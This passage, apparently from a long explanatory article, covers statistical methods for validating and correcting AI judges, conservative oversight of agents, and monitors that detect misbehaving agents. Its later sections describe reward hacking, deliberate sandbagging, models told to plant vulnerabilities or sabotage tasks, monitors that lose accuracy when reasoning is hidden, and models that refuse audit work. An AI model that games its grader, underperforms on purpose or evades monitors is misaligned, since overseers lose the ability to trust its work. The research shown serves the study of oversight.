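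The AI judges agreed with each other much more than with people. On covert requests, GPT-5.5 matched the human majority 77.7 per cent of the time and Claude 76.6 per cent. If the two agreed as often on the audited responses as on the rest, Claude made the same choice in about 85 per cent of the cases where GPT-5.5 differed from the human majority. Using Claude to audit GPT-5.5 would then have missed most of these cases.

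### High agreement with few errors caught

When bad outputs are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still agree with people almost all the time. Tang and Qu (2026) showed this with grammar benchmarks in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one of which the benchmark labels as acceptable. A language model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence a higher probability. Native speakers don't always accept the labels, so benchmark builders pay people to check them, though AI validators would be cheaper.

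About 20 people judged each of 348 English sentence pairs from BLiMP, one of the benchmarks. For 19 of these pairs, at least half preferred the sentence that BLiMP labels unacceptable. Tang and Qu asked three AI models to choose the more natural sentence in every pair. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7 to 95.3 per cent of pairs, while a panel of five people agreed with the other human judges on 93.4 per cent. But the models rejected only 9 to 20 per cent of the labels that people rejected, whereas a single person rejected 47 per cent.

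A validator that accepted every label without reading the sentences would also have agreed with people about 95 per cent of the time, because people rejected so few labels. The problem shows in the validator's specificity, which is the share of those rejected labels that it catches.

When Tang and Qu asked the models to rate each sentence separately, the models caught 38 to 52 per cent of the bad labels but also flagged many more good ones. They then compared the validators with panels of people using F1, which accounts for both missed labels and false alarms. No AI validator did better than one human judge in English or Quebec French. The English comparison relies on only 19 rejected labels, and the gap between the best validator and a panel of three people could be due to chance. In the French set, which has 112 rejected labels, most validators were clearly worse than a panel of five.

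The validators' false alarms also tended to fall on pairs that small models more often got wrong. Among pairs whose labels people supported, ten small open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the main AI validator had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. This hardly changed the models' ranking, but it made all of them look closer to mastering grammar than they were. When Tang and Qu repeated the test in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, the gap between flagged and accepted pairs was smaller, at 13.4 points.

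Many of the benchmark items that AI validators flag are valid and especially hard for models, likely because validators and tested models learned from similar text and rate the same sentences as unnatural. In one French pair, 11 of 12 native speakers preferred the sentence with "copinages" to the one with "plugs", but six of the seven AI validators flagged the label, and eight of the ten tested models preferred "plugs". Tang and Qu therefore recommend that benchmark builders send flagged items to people instead of deleting them.

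### Replacing one annotator with a judge

Agreement statistics have no built-in passing score, so an auditor who finds a kappa of 0.7 still has to decide whether the judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes deciding by testing whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually between 50 and 100 labelled outputs.

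The test removes one annotator and compares that person and the judge with the remaining annotators. For each output, the judge and the removed annotator are each scored by the share of remaining annotators who gave the same verdict. The higher score wins, and a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose three people label an answer "pass", "pass" and "fail", and the judge passes it. If the test removes the person who failed it, the judge matches both remaining people and wins. If it removes one of the others, the remaining two are split, so the judge and the removed person both score 0.5 and tie.

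Let ρᶠ be the share of outputs on which the judge wins or ties against a given annotator, and ρʰ the share on which the annotator wins or ties. A statistical test then checks whether

ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

The allowance ε accounts for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the comparison for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and approve the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators. With ε at 0.2 and enough data, a judge that wins or ties on 75 per cent of outputs can count as beating an expert who does so on 90 per cent. A judge that passes is good enough given its lower cost but may still be worse than an expert, so someone has to decide whether that trade is acceptable.

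The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Results depended heavily on the question. On images of skin lesions, the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. With only instructions, no model passed on a set of chatbot comparisons or a set of summaries. Two passed on the summaries after the researchers added four labelled examples to the prompt.

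In many projects, different people label different outputs, which makes this comparison difficult. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea by repeatedly drawing a small panel of human labels for each output, replacing one label with the judge's, and checking that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set margin. About 100 outputs are often enough for the test. AI models passed in about half of the real-world cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

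Both tests reward a judge for being close to the group. In the alternative annotator test, the ideal judge for pass-or-fail questions always predicts the majority vote. Matching the majority is sensible if annotators make different mistakes, because the majority then tends to be right more often than any one annotator, but it doesn't help if they share a misconception.

### When more than one verdict is right

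People can also disagree without anyone being wrong, when the criterion allows more than one reading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They argue that the usual audit handles these tasks badly because it makes each rater choose a single answer.

Half of the raters might consider a comment clearly not toxic, while the other half think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels. If everyone in the second group chooses "toxic" when they have to pick one, the labels split 50–50. If they all choose "not toxic", the labels are unanimous. The raters hold the same views in both cases, but an auditor would see a contested comment in the first and a clear one in the second.

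Guerdan and colleagues express this as an equation:

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

Here *θ* describes which sets of answers people find reasonable on careful reflection. *E* adds the effect of lapses in attention, *F* describes how people choose one answer from the set they find reasonable, and *O* is the distribution of labels the auditor sees. An ordinary audit compares the judge with *O*, but the auditor wants to know *θ*. The audit will therefore mark down a judge that shares people's views but resolves unclear cases differently, and favour one that matches people's forced choices without sharing their views. The researchers found that standard validation could select a judge that performed about a third worse than the one selected by methods that account for indeterminacy.

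They suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. For yes-or-no questions, a "maybe" option serves the same purpose if the instructions require raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Raters can also use "maybe" to avoid difficult decisions, so it suits questions of taste or interpretation better than questions with a correct answer. On LongDS-Bench, for instance, a "maybe" would usually mean that the rater had not finished checking the numbers.

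The auditor should also test the judge on the decision it will make. If a platform removes comments that at least half of people would call toxic, the auditor can count how often the judge and the human raters would make the same decision about removal. The judge with the best average agreement may not be the one that matches the raters most often on these decisions.

### Agreement and validity

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises a more basic objection by applying measurement theory to AI judges. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The paper examines four common assumptions behind the use of AI judges, and says that researchers need to assess reliability and validity for each use.

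Agreement with human labels does not establish validity. Suppose the better answers in an audit sample are also longer. A judge that prefers long answers regardless of quality will agree with people fairly often, and kappa won't reveal the flaw. The problem appears when someone submits a long, bad answer, or when a model in training learns that length earns a higher reward.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) used small edits to text to test whether AI judges ignore changes of style and respond to changes of meaning. The style edits should have left the verdict the same. For the meaning edits, human annotators established which way the verdict should move. On scales from 0 to 1, seven judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of style but only 0.319 for responding to changes of meaning. They tended to detect when a claim became broader (from "some patients" to "most patients") but mostly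 missed when it became more certain (from "may cause" to "causes"). A judge like this could give very consistent verdicts and still often miss that a medical summary overstates its evidence.

Audits are still useful despite this objection. Low agreement is enough to reject a judge for most purposes, and high agreement on a varied sample is some evidence that the judge is tracking the right quality. But in an ordinary sample, some features occur together, such as length and quality, and an audit can't separate them. Edited pairs can separate them, and Farrow and colleagues used the same approach when they inserted medical errors into otherwise unchanged responses.

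Researchers who look for biases in judges usually start from a list, which leaves out any bias they haven't thought of. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, identified 12 potential biases and modified answers automatically to test for each one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also tested 12 biases and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several of them.

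*Auditing the Judge* (ICML 2026) presents HUB-J, a method that uses human labels to find an AI judge's biases. It first collects cases where the judge and people disagree and looks for features of the answers that could explain the disagreement. It then takes cases where they agree, changes one of those features, and records how the judge's decision shifts. Since the judge matched people before the change, a different verdict afterwards suggests that the feature influenced it. Finally, HUB-J uses a regression to estimate the effect of each bias and remove it from the judge's decisions, without retraining the judge. The paper reports that HUB-J found both known and new biases and consistently reduced the number of decisions that these biases flipped.

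HUB-J depends on the human labels being better than the judge's verdicts where the two differ. If the annotators were careless, it could treat their mistakes as evidence of a bias in the judge and change verdicts that were right. It also can't detect a bias that people share with the judge, such as a preference for confident answers over accurate ones, because the labels and verdicts will agree.

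## Correcting scores with a small human sample

Once an audit has estimated an AI judge's sensitivity and specificity, anyone can use them to correct the share of outputs that the judge passed. The correction estimates how many outputs were good from how many passed and how often the judge errs in each direction, but it doesn't change individual verdicts.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies judges that compare two outputs. It finds that the comparisons alone carry no information about how much of a judge's preference reflects quality and how much reflects bias. One of its remedies is to collect a few trusted labels.

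### The correction formula

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the two ways in which an output can pass. Let *θ* be the true share of good outputs and *p* the share that the judge passes. The judge passes good outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly passes bad ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. On average, therefore,

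*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 700 of 1,000 outputs. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40/0.65, or 61.5 per cent. As a check, the judge would pass about 585 of 615 good outputs and about 115 of 385 bad ones, which makes 700.

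This judge's raw score is too high for most models. Its wrong passes and wrong rejections cancel out when 86 per cent of a model's outputs are good, and the raw score is too low for any model better than that. Raw scores also understate the differences between models. Because the denominator is 0.65, two models whose true rates are 10 points apart differ by only 6.5 points in raw score.

### Two sources of uncertainty

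The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge has graded only a sample of the outputs that the model could produce, and because people have labelled only a small calibration set. Write *q*₁ for sensitivity and *q*₀ for specificity, *n* for the number of outputs that the judge grades, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as approximately

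[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

The first term comes from the graded sample, and the other two come from the calibration set. With 1,000 graded outputs and 100 labels of each type, the 95 per cent interval in the example is 61.5 per cent plus or minus about 8 points. The calibration set causes about 70 per cent of the variance, so even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would reduce the margin only to 6.7 points. (The paper's own interval also includes small adjustments for calibration sets with few labels, which hardly change this result.)

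The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it is least reliable when the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, and no formula can recover the true share of good outputs from its pass rate. If they add up to slightly more than 1, the divisor is close to zero and the correction magnifies sampling errors.

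Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between good and bad outputs. A small pilot, with perhaps 10 of each, gives rough error rates. The best ratio is then approximately

*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)]

More labels should go to the type of output on which the judge errs more often, and to the type that is more common. In the example the two nearly cancel out. The judge errs six times as often on bad outputs, but it passes far more outputs than it rejects, so the rule divides 200 labels into 102 bad and 98 good. The split would be 142 bad and 58 good if the raw pass rate were 50 per cent. Such a split is hard to arrange because nobody knows which outputs are good until a person has labelled them, and choosing them by the judge's verdict distorts the estimated error rates unless the auditor reweights the sample.

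If people instead used the same 200 labels to grade random outputs directly, without the judge, the margin would be 6.7 points, which is better than the 8 points from the correction. Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected judge does better than human labels alone only if its sensitivity and specificity are both above about 0.854, assuming the two are equal and the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs. Even at 0.90, it does better only when the true rate is between 17 and 83 per cent.

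Lee and colleagues tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge six older models. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the intervals contained the true win rate at least 95 per cent of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. According to their conference poster, none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena was yet accurate enough to beat using human labels alone.

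### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though a random sample of labels is also direct evidence about the model. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the labels for both purposes.

People label a random sample of the outputs under test. The estimate is the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs, plus the average difference on the labelled ones (human labels minus the judge's verdicts). Suppose the judge passes 70 per cent of 800 unlabelled outputs. Of the 200 labelled outputs, the judge passes 140 and people pass 123. The judge's pass rate on these is 8.5 points too high, so the estimate is 61.5 per cent. The calculation doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it also works for scores on a scale.

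If the judge is poor, this estimate can be less precise than one based on the labels alone. A refined version takes a weighted average of the two estimates and relies less on the judge when its verdicts track the labels less closely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, with the best weight, the result is never less precise than using the labels alone. They also prove that no other unbiased method is more precise for pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen labels.

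The variance formulas give these margins for the running example:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judge verdicts, uncorrected | 70% | ±2.8 points |
| Correction formula, 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels | 61.5% | ±8.0 points |
| 200 human labels, no judge | 61.5% | ±6.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, 1,000 outputs of which people label 200 | 61.5% | ±5.3 points |

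The uncorrected score has the narrowest margin, but it is the only one whose interval, about 67 to 73 per cent, misses the true score.

Prediction-powered inference also has a drawback, because its labels must come from the outputs under test. Suppose an auditor reuses labels from an earlier model whose outputs were good only 40 per cent of the time. The same judge would have passed 56 per cent of them, which is 16 points too high. Subtracting 16 from the new model's raw 70 gives 54 per cent instead of 61.5. The correction formula would still give the right answer, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and prefer the formula for that reason. The formula has this advantage only if the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next.

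### How many human reviews a study needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, asks how many human reviews a study needs to reach a chosen precision. In her design, an AI judge rates all *N* outputs and people review a random *n* of them. The estimator, which is closely related to prediction-powered inference, remains valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly, because the investigator sets each output's chance of being reviewed.

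Let *n*\* be the number of reviews that the study would need without a judge, and *R*² the squared correlation between people's ratings and what the judge's ratings predict. Kim's formula then rearranges to

*n* = (1 − *R*²) / (1/*n*\* − *R*²/*N*)

If a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge and *R*² is 0.70, 2,000 judge ratings reduce the number of reviews needed to 65. Even 400 judge ratings reduce it to below 100. More ratings bring the number closer to a floor of *n*\*(1 − *R*²), where *n* is the number of reviews needed without a judge. Here the floor is 60. When *R*² is low, extra ratings barely help. If a study would need 100 reviews without a judge and *R*² is 0.1, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the reviews needed only from 95 to 92.

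*R*² can be much lower than the agreement rate suggests. The judge in the running example agrees with people on 85 per cent of outputs, but its *R*² is only 0.48. With 1,000 verdicts from that judge, a study needs 116 human reviews to match the precision of 200 reviews without it. This reduction supports Kim's view that a judge can be useful even if it doesn't agree with people closely enough to replace them.

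If the judge predicts people's ratings better for some kinds of output than others, people should review more of the kinds it predicts badly. Kim describes two groups of 500 outputs with *R*² values of 0.8 and 0.3. The smallest design that matches 200 reviews takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. She contrasts this with a design that needs 195 but sends most of the reviews to the group where the judge predicts well. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the realistic saving is small, at most 12.9 per cent across the cases she compares.

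The weak point of this calculation is *R*², which has to come from a pilot study. If the pilot estimate is 0.70 but the true value is 0.48, the 65 reviews give the precision of about 120 reviews instead of 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low *R*². Her method also treats human ratings as the gold standard, so it can't correct for careless or inconsistent reviewers.

As a rough guide, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition and measure. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is below 0.2, it suggests improving the judge or discarding its verdicts and analysing the human labels alone. Anyone who tunes the judge should use separate data, because a judge will agree better with the labels it was tuned on than with new ones. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell,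 Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing which outputs people should label. Their estimates of the judge's agreement with people were up to 41 per cent more precise than those from random sampling.

### The factor-of-two limit

A judge with an *R*² close to 1 would make human reviews almost unnecessary. Dorner and colleagues prove that *R*² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test gives a good answer. Such a judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. The result applies to pass-or-fail scores, labels on a random sample, and methods whose estimates are right on average.

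If a judge is right no more often than the model it grades, at least half of the answers it rejects are good. Suppose that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that the judge's verdict is also right 900 times. The judge then makes 100 errors, and there are 100 bad answers to find. If it catches all of them, its errors must all be wrong rejections, so it rejects 200 answers, of which 100 are good. If it catches only 60, the 40 it misses are errors and its other 60 errors are wrong rejections, so it rejects 120 answers, of which 60 are good. If the judge made more than 100 errors, more than half of its rejections would be wrong.

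In the best case, the judge catches every bad answer, so people know that the 800 answers it passes are right. Each of the 200 rejected answers has an even chance of being right until a person checks it, which gives a variance of 0.25. Since these are a fifth of all the answers, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the judge, the variance would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A hundred labels are therefore as useful as 0.09/0.05 × 100 = 180 labels without the judge. As both error rates approach zero, this figure approaches 200 but never exceeds it.

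Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the best possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below two. Newer models have surpassed all of these judges, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to that of the model it grades, so a better judge doesn't increase the saving if the models it grades have improved as much.

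The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, for example when the judge has a reliable reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving in expert labels rises to a factor of four. Even where the limit applies, halving the cost of expert labels is worthwhile, though a developer that needed hundreds of labels would still need hundreds.

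Grading without human labels is riskier for a strong model than for a weak one. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and several new models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer disagrees with the judge's and loses a mark, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### How a calibration expires

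A calibration describes how a judge performs on particular outputs. Suppose a new model also gets a raw score of 70 per cent, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge's specificity on them is 0.60 instead of 0.70. The corrected score is then (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30/0.55, or 54.5 per cent. Anyone who reuses the old calibration will still report 61.5 per cent and conclude that the two models are equally good. If the new model's true rate were 56 per cent, its raw score would be 70.8 per cent and the old calibration would correct that to 62.8 per cent, so the worse model would appear slightly better.

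Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger error of this kind in real data when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 points higher, but the judges were much worse at grading its answers. For the judge Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction formula, with one calibration for both models, widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

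On mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between the models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval again excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when they are low or differ between models. This removes much of the formula's cost advantage, because checking whether a calibration carries over to a new model requires labels from that model.

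Even a small change to the judge calls for a new calibration. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the mix of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's prompt can inflate its pass rate. Someone who changes the examples may therefore need to estimate the judge's error rates again.

### Training against the judge

Training a model against a judge lowers the judge's specificity, even if the judge itself doesn't change, because training removes bad outputs that the judge catches and leaves those that it misses. In the running example, the judge rejects 269 of the 385 bad outputs and passes the other 115 or so. If training halves the numbers of good and bad outputs that the judge rejects, and changes nothing else, about 135 of the bad outputs that it catches remain, along with all 115 that it misses. Its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.54. The model has improved from 61.5 to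 70.6 per cent good outputs, but the old calibration would put it at 80.5 per cent. In one training run in 2026, a judge's accuracy fell.

A model in training can also produce outputs unlike any in the calibration set. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects reward models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimised language models against a proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

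For the method that keeps the best of many answers, the gain in gold score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. The constant *α* is the initial rate of improvement, and *β* reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gain is largest at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a different shape but also rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the problem.

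Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, a preference for longer answers may work within that range but fail once optimisation produces much longer ones. The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, with a reward model standing in for people, so its curves don't show how much training is safe for a current model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how many human comparisons it takes to postpone this point. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that training may use. The theory fitted experiments with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and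 risks exploiting the proxy. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

That result concerns comparisons people make before optimisation starts. Developers can instead collect fresh labels on the model's current outputs and retrain the reward model several times during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that this should raise the final gold score, with diminishing returns from each extra round, but they did not test the assumptions behind that calculation.

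New labels are also the safest way to correct scores after training. Checking whether the old calibration still holds takes many labels. An auditor who wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in specificity from 0.70 to 0.60 needs about 350 labelled bad outputs from each model. Prediction-powered inference with 100 or 200 new labels does not require this check, because it does not use the old calibration.

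## Sending verdicts to people who can overrule them

Correcting an overall score doesn't change the wrong verdicts behind it. To fix those, people have to review individual cases, and they rarely have time to review them all. In selective evaluation, the AI judge gives a confidence level with each verdict. Verdicts with confidence above a threshold stand, and the rest go to a person, which is called escalation. The threshold is set using cases that people have already labelled.

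### Setting the threshold

Suppose an auditor wants the verdicts that are not sent to people to match human judgement at least 90 per cent of the time. The auditor could take some labelled cases and lower the confidence threshold until the judge disagrees with people on 10 per cent of the cases above it. This method is unreliable because the judge can easily agree with people more often on a small sample than on the full set. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tried it in *Trust or Escalate* with GPT-4 Turbo judging pairs of summaries, and it reached the target in only 47.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

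The paper's own procedure is more cautious. It starts at a very high threshold, which few cases pass, and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the disagreements and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops before that bound exceeds the limit. For example, 14 disagreements in 200 cases is a rate of 7 per cent, but the upper bound at 90 per cent confidence is 9.9 per cent, just within a 10 per cent limit. A fifteenth disagreement would raise the bound to about 10.5 per cent.

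The result is a guarantee of the form

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *α* is the rate of disagreement that the auditor will accept. It holds with probability 1 − *δ*, and *δ* allows for an unlucky calibration set. With *α* and *δ* both at 0.1 and 500 labelled comparisons, the procedure reached the target in 90.8 per cent of trials and let 55.7 per cent of the verdicts stand.

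In this system, a case below the threshold goes to a stronger and more expensive judge. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. The natural last step would be to send the case to a person, but Jung and colleagues didn't test this. People would have to decide 44,300 out of 100,000 comparisons, and many of those would be hard for them too. On a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 90.2 per cent of annotators agreed with the majority choice where the system gave a verdict, compared with 81.5 per cent where it gave none. One reviewer may therefore not be enough to settle an escalated case.

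The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The system still reached its targets more than 90 per cent of the time. This result is reassuring about an ordinary change of model, but not about a model trained against the judge.

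The guarantee is also an average over all accepted verdicts. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 94 per cent of ordinary cases but only 55 per cent of a rarer type, which makes up a tenth of the accepted verdicts. The overall rate is 90.1 per cent, so the judge meets the target while doing little better than a coin toss on the rarer type. An auditor who cares about that type needs to calibrate separately for it.

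How many cases people have to review depends on how well the judge's confidence predicts human agreement. GPT-4 Turbo was badly overconfident. On one set of chatbot answers, it agreed with people 72 per cent of the time, and its confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement by about 22 points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to about 10 points by showing the judge labelled examples from five simulated annotators in turn and averaging the results. Newer models have surpassed all the judges in this study. With a better judge, people would have fewer verdicts to review, but the statistical argument would be the same.

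### Adjusting caution as an agent works

Jung and colleagues set the threshold once, before the judge starts work, but an agent that acts over many steps may meet situations unlike any in the calibration set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that keeps adjusting instead.

The agent proposes several actions and rates the usefulness of each. One option is always a safe default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also scores every option. For each action *a*, the method adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the default. This gives a penalty Δ(*a*), and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

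*U*(*a*) − *λ*Δ(*a*)

Here *U* is the agent's own rating and *λ* is the weight on the overseers' concern. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and updates the weight:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(ℓ − *α*)

The target rate of harm is *α*, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 0.05 and *η* at 0.3, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful action, which is why the long-run rate of harm settles at no more than one in 20.

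After *t* actions, the average loss is at most

*α* + [(*λ*\* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1]/*t*

where *λ*₀ is the starting weight and *λ*\* is the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. If *λ*₀ is 0 and *λ*\* is 3, the bound after 300 actions is 8.7 per cent, and it approaches 5 per cent as the agent continues. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does require the default to be harmless, the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and someone to observe the loss.

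Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and the most thorough one had a 50 per cent chance of containing a vulnerability the researchers had told the model to insert. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each reviewed the patches alongside four random files from the project. The default was the quickest patch, which never contained a planted vulnerability.

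| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0% | 12.0% |
| The method, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| The method, with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept to its targets, but at 5 per cent it gave up most of the benefit of the thorough patches.

The researchers knew which patches were harmful because they had requested the vulnerabilities. In ordinary use, someone would have to identify the harmful patches. If a checker notices only half of them, the method holds the detected rate at 5 per cent, but the true rate could be 10 per cent. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the feedback do little damage if they average out, but missed vulnerabilities always make the measured rate too low. The method also becomes stricter only after a failure,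 and they consider it less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

### The review load

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to test how well AI monitors detect misbehaviour by agents. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and confirmed that 1,014 were harmless. Most of the other reviewed transcripts show reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The two kinds of example differ in quality because METR found 103 transcripts in which models cheated without any prompting, but produced most of the sandbagging by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks and then removing mentions of the instruction from the model's reasoning.

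Each monitor scored transcripts from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5 per cent of harmless transcripts during an evaluation. At that false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. Detection of sandbagging had improved little in a year, despite better models. Sandbagging is probably harder to detect partly because deliberate failure can look like honest failure, whereas cheating usually leaves traces in the code. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from its monitors, they became worse at detecting sandbagging,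 but their detection of reward hacking hardly changed. Two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts under METR's original prompt.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent sounds low, but most transcripts in ordinary use are harmless. Suppose a monitor with an 80 per cent catch rate reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are bad. It flags 800 of the bad ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so about six in seven flags are false. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each flag, the 5,750 flags take about 1,440 hours, or 36 working weeks. The monitor still misses 200 bad transcripts. The proportion of true flags depends heavily on how common the behaviour is:

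| Share of transcripts that are bad | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (as in MALT's reviewed transcripts) | 49,600 | 1,900 | 96% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The same monitor can therefore do very well on a test set and still send reviewers an overwhelming number of false alarms in deployment. Raising the threshold for flagging transcripts gives reviewers less to read but lets more bad transcripts through.

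Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Those estimates are less reliable when the behaviour is rare. In the example, the monitor flags 5.75 per cent of the transcripts, and the correction from the previous section gives the right answer, (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 1 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate has risen to 6 per cent and the calculation still assumes 5, it gives 2.3 per cent. Even an estimate from 1,014 harmless transcripts, the number that people checked for MALT, leaves a margin of about 1.3 points on a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so an auditor could not tell a true rate of 1 per cent from zero.

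### Confident errors

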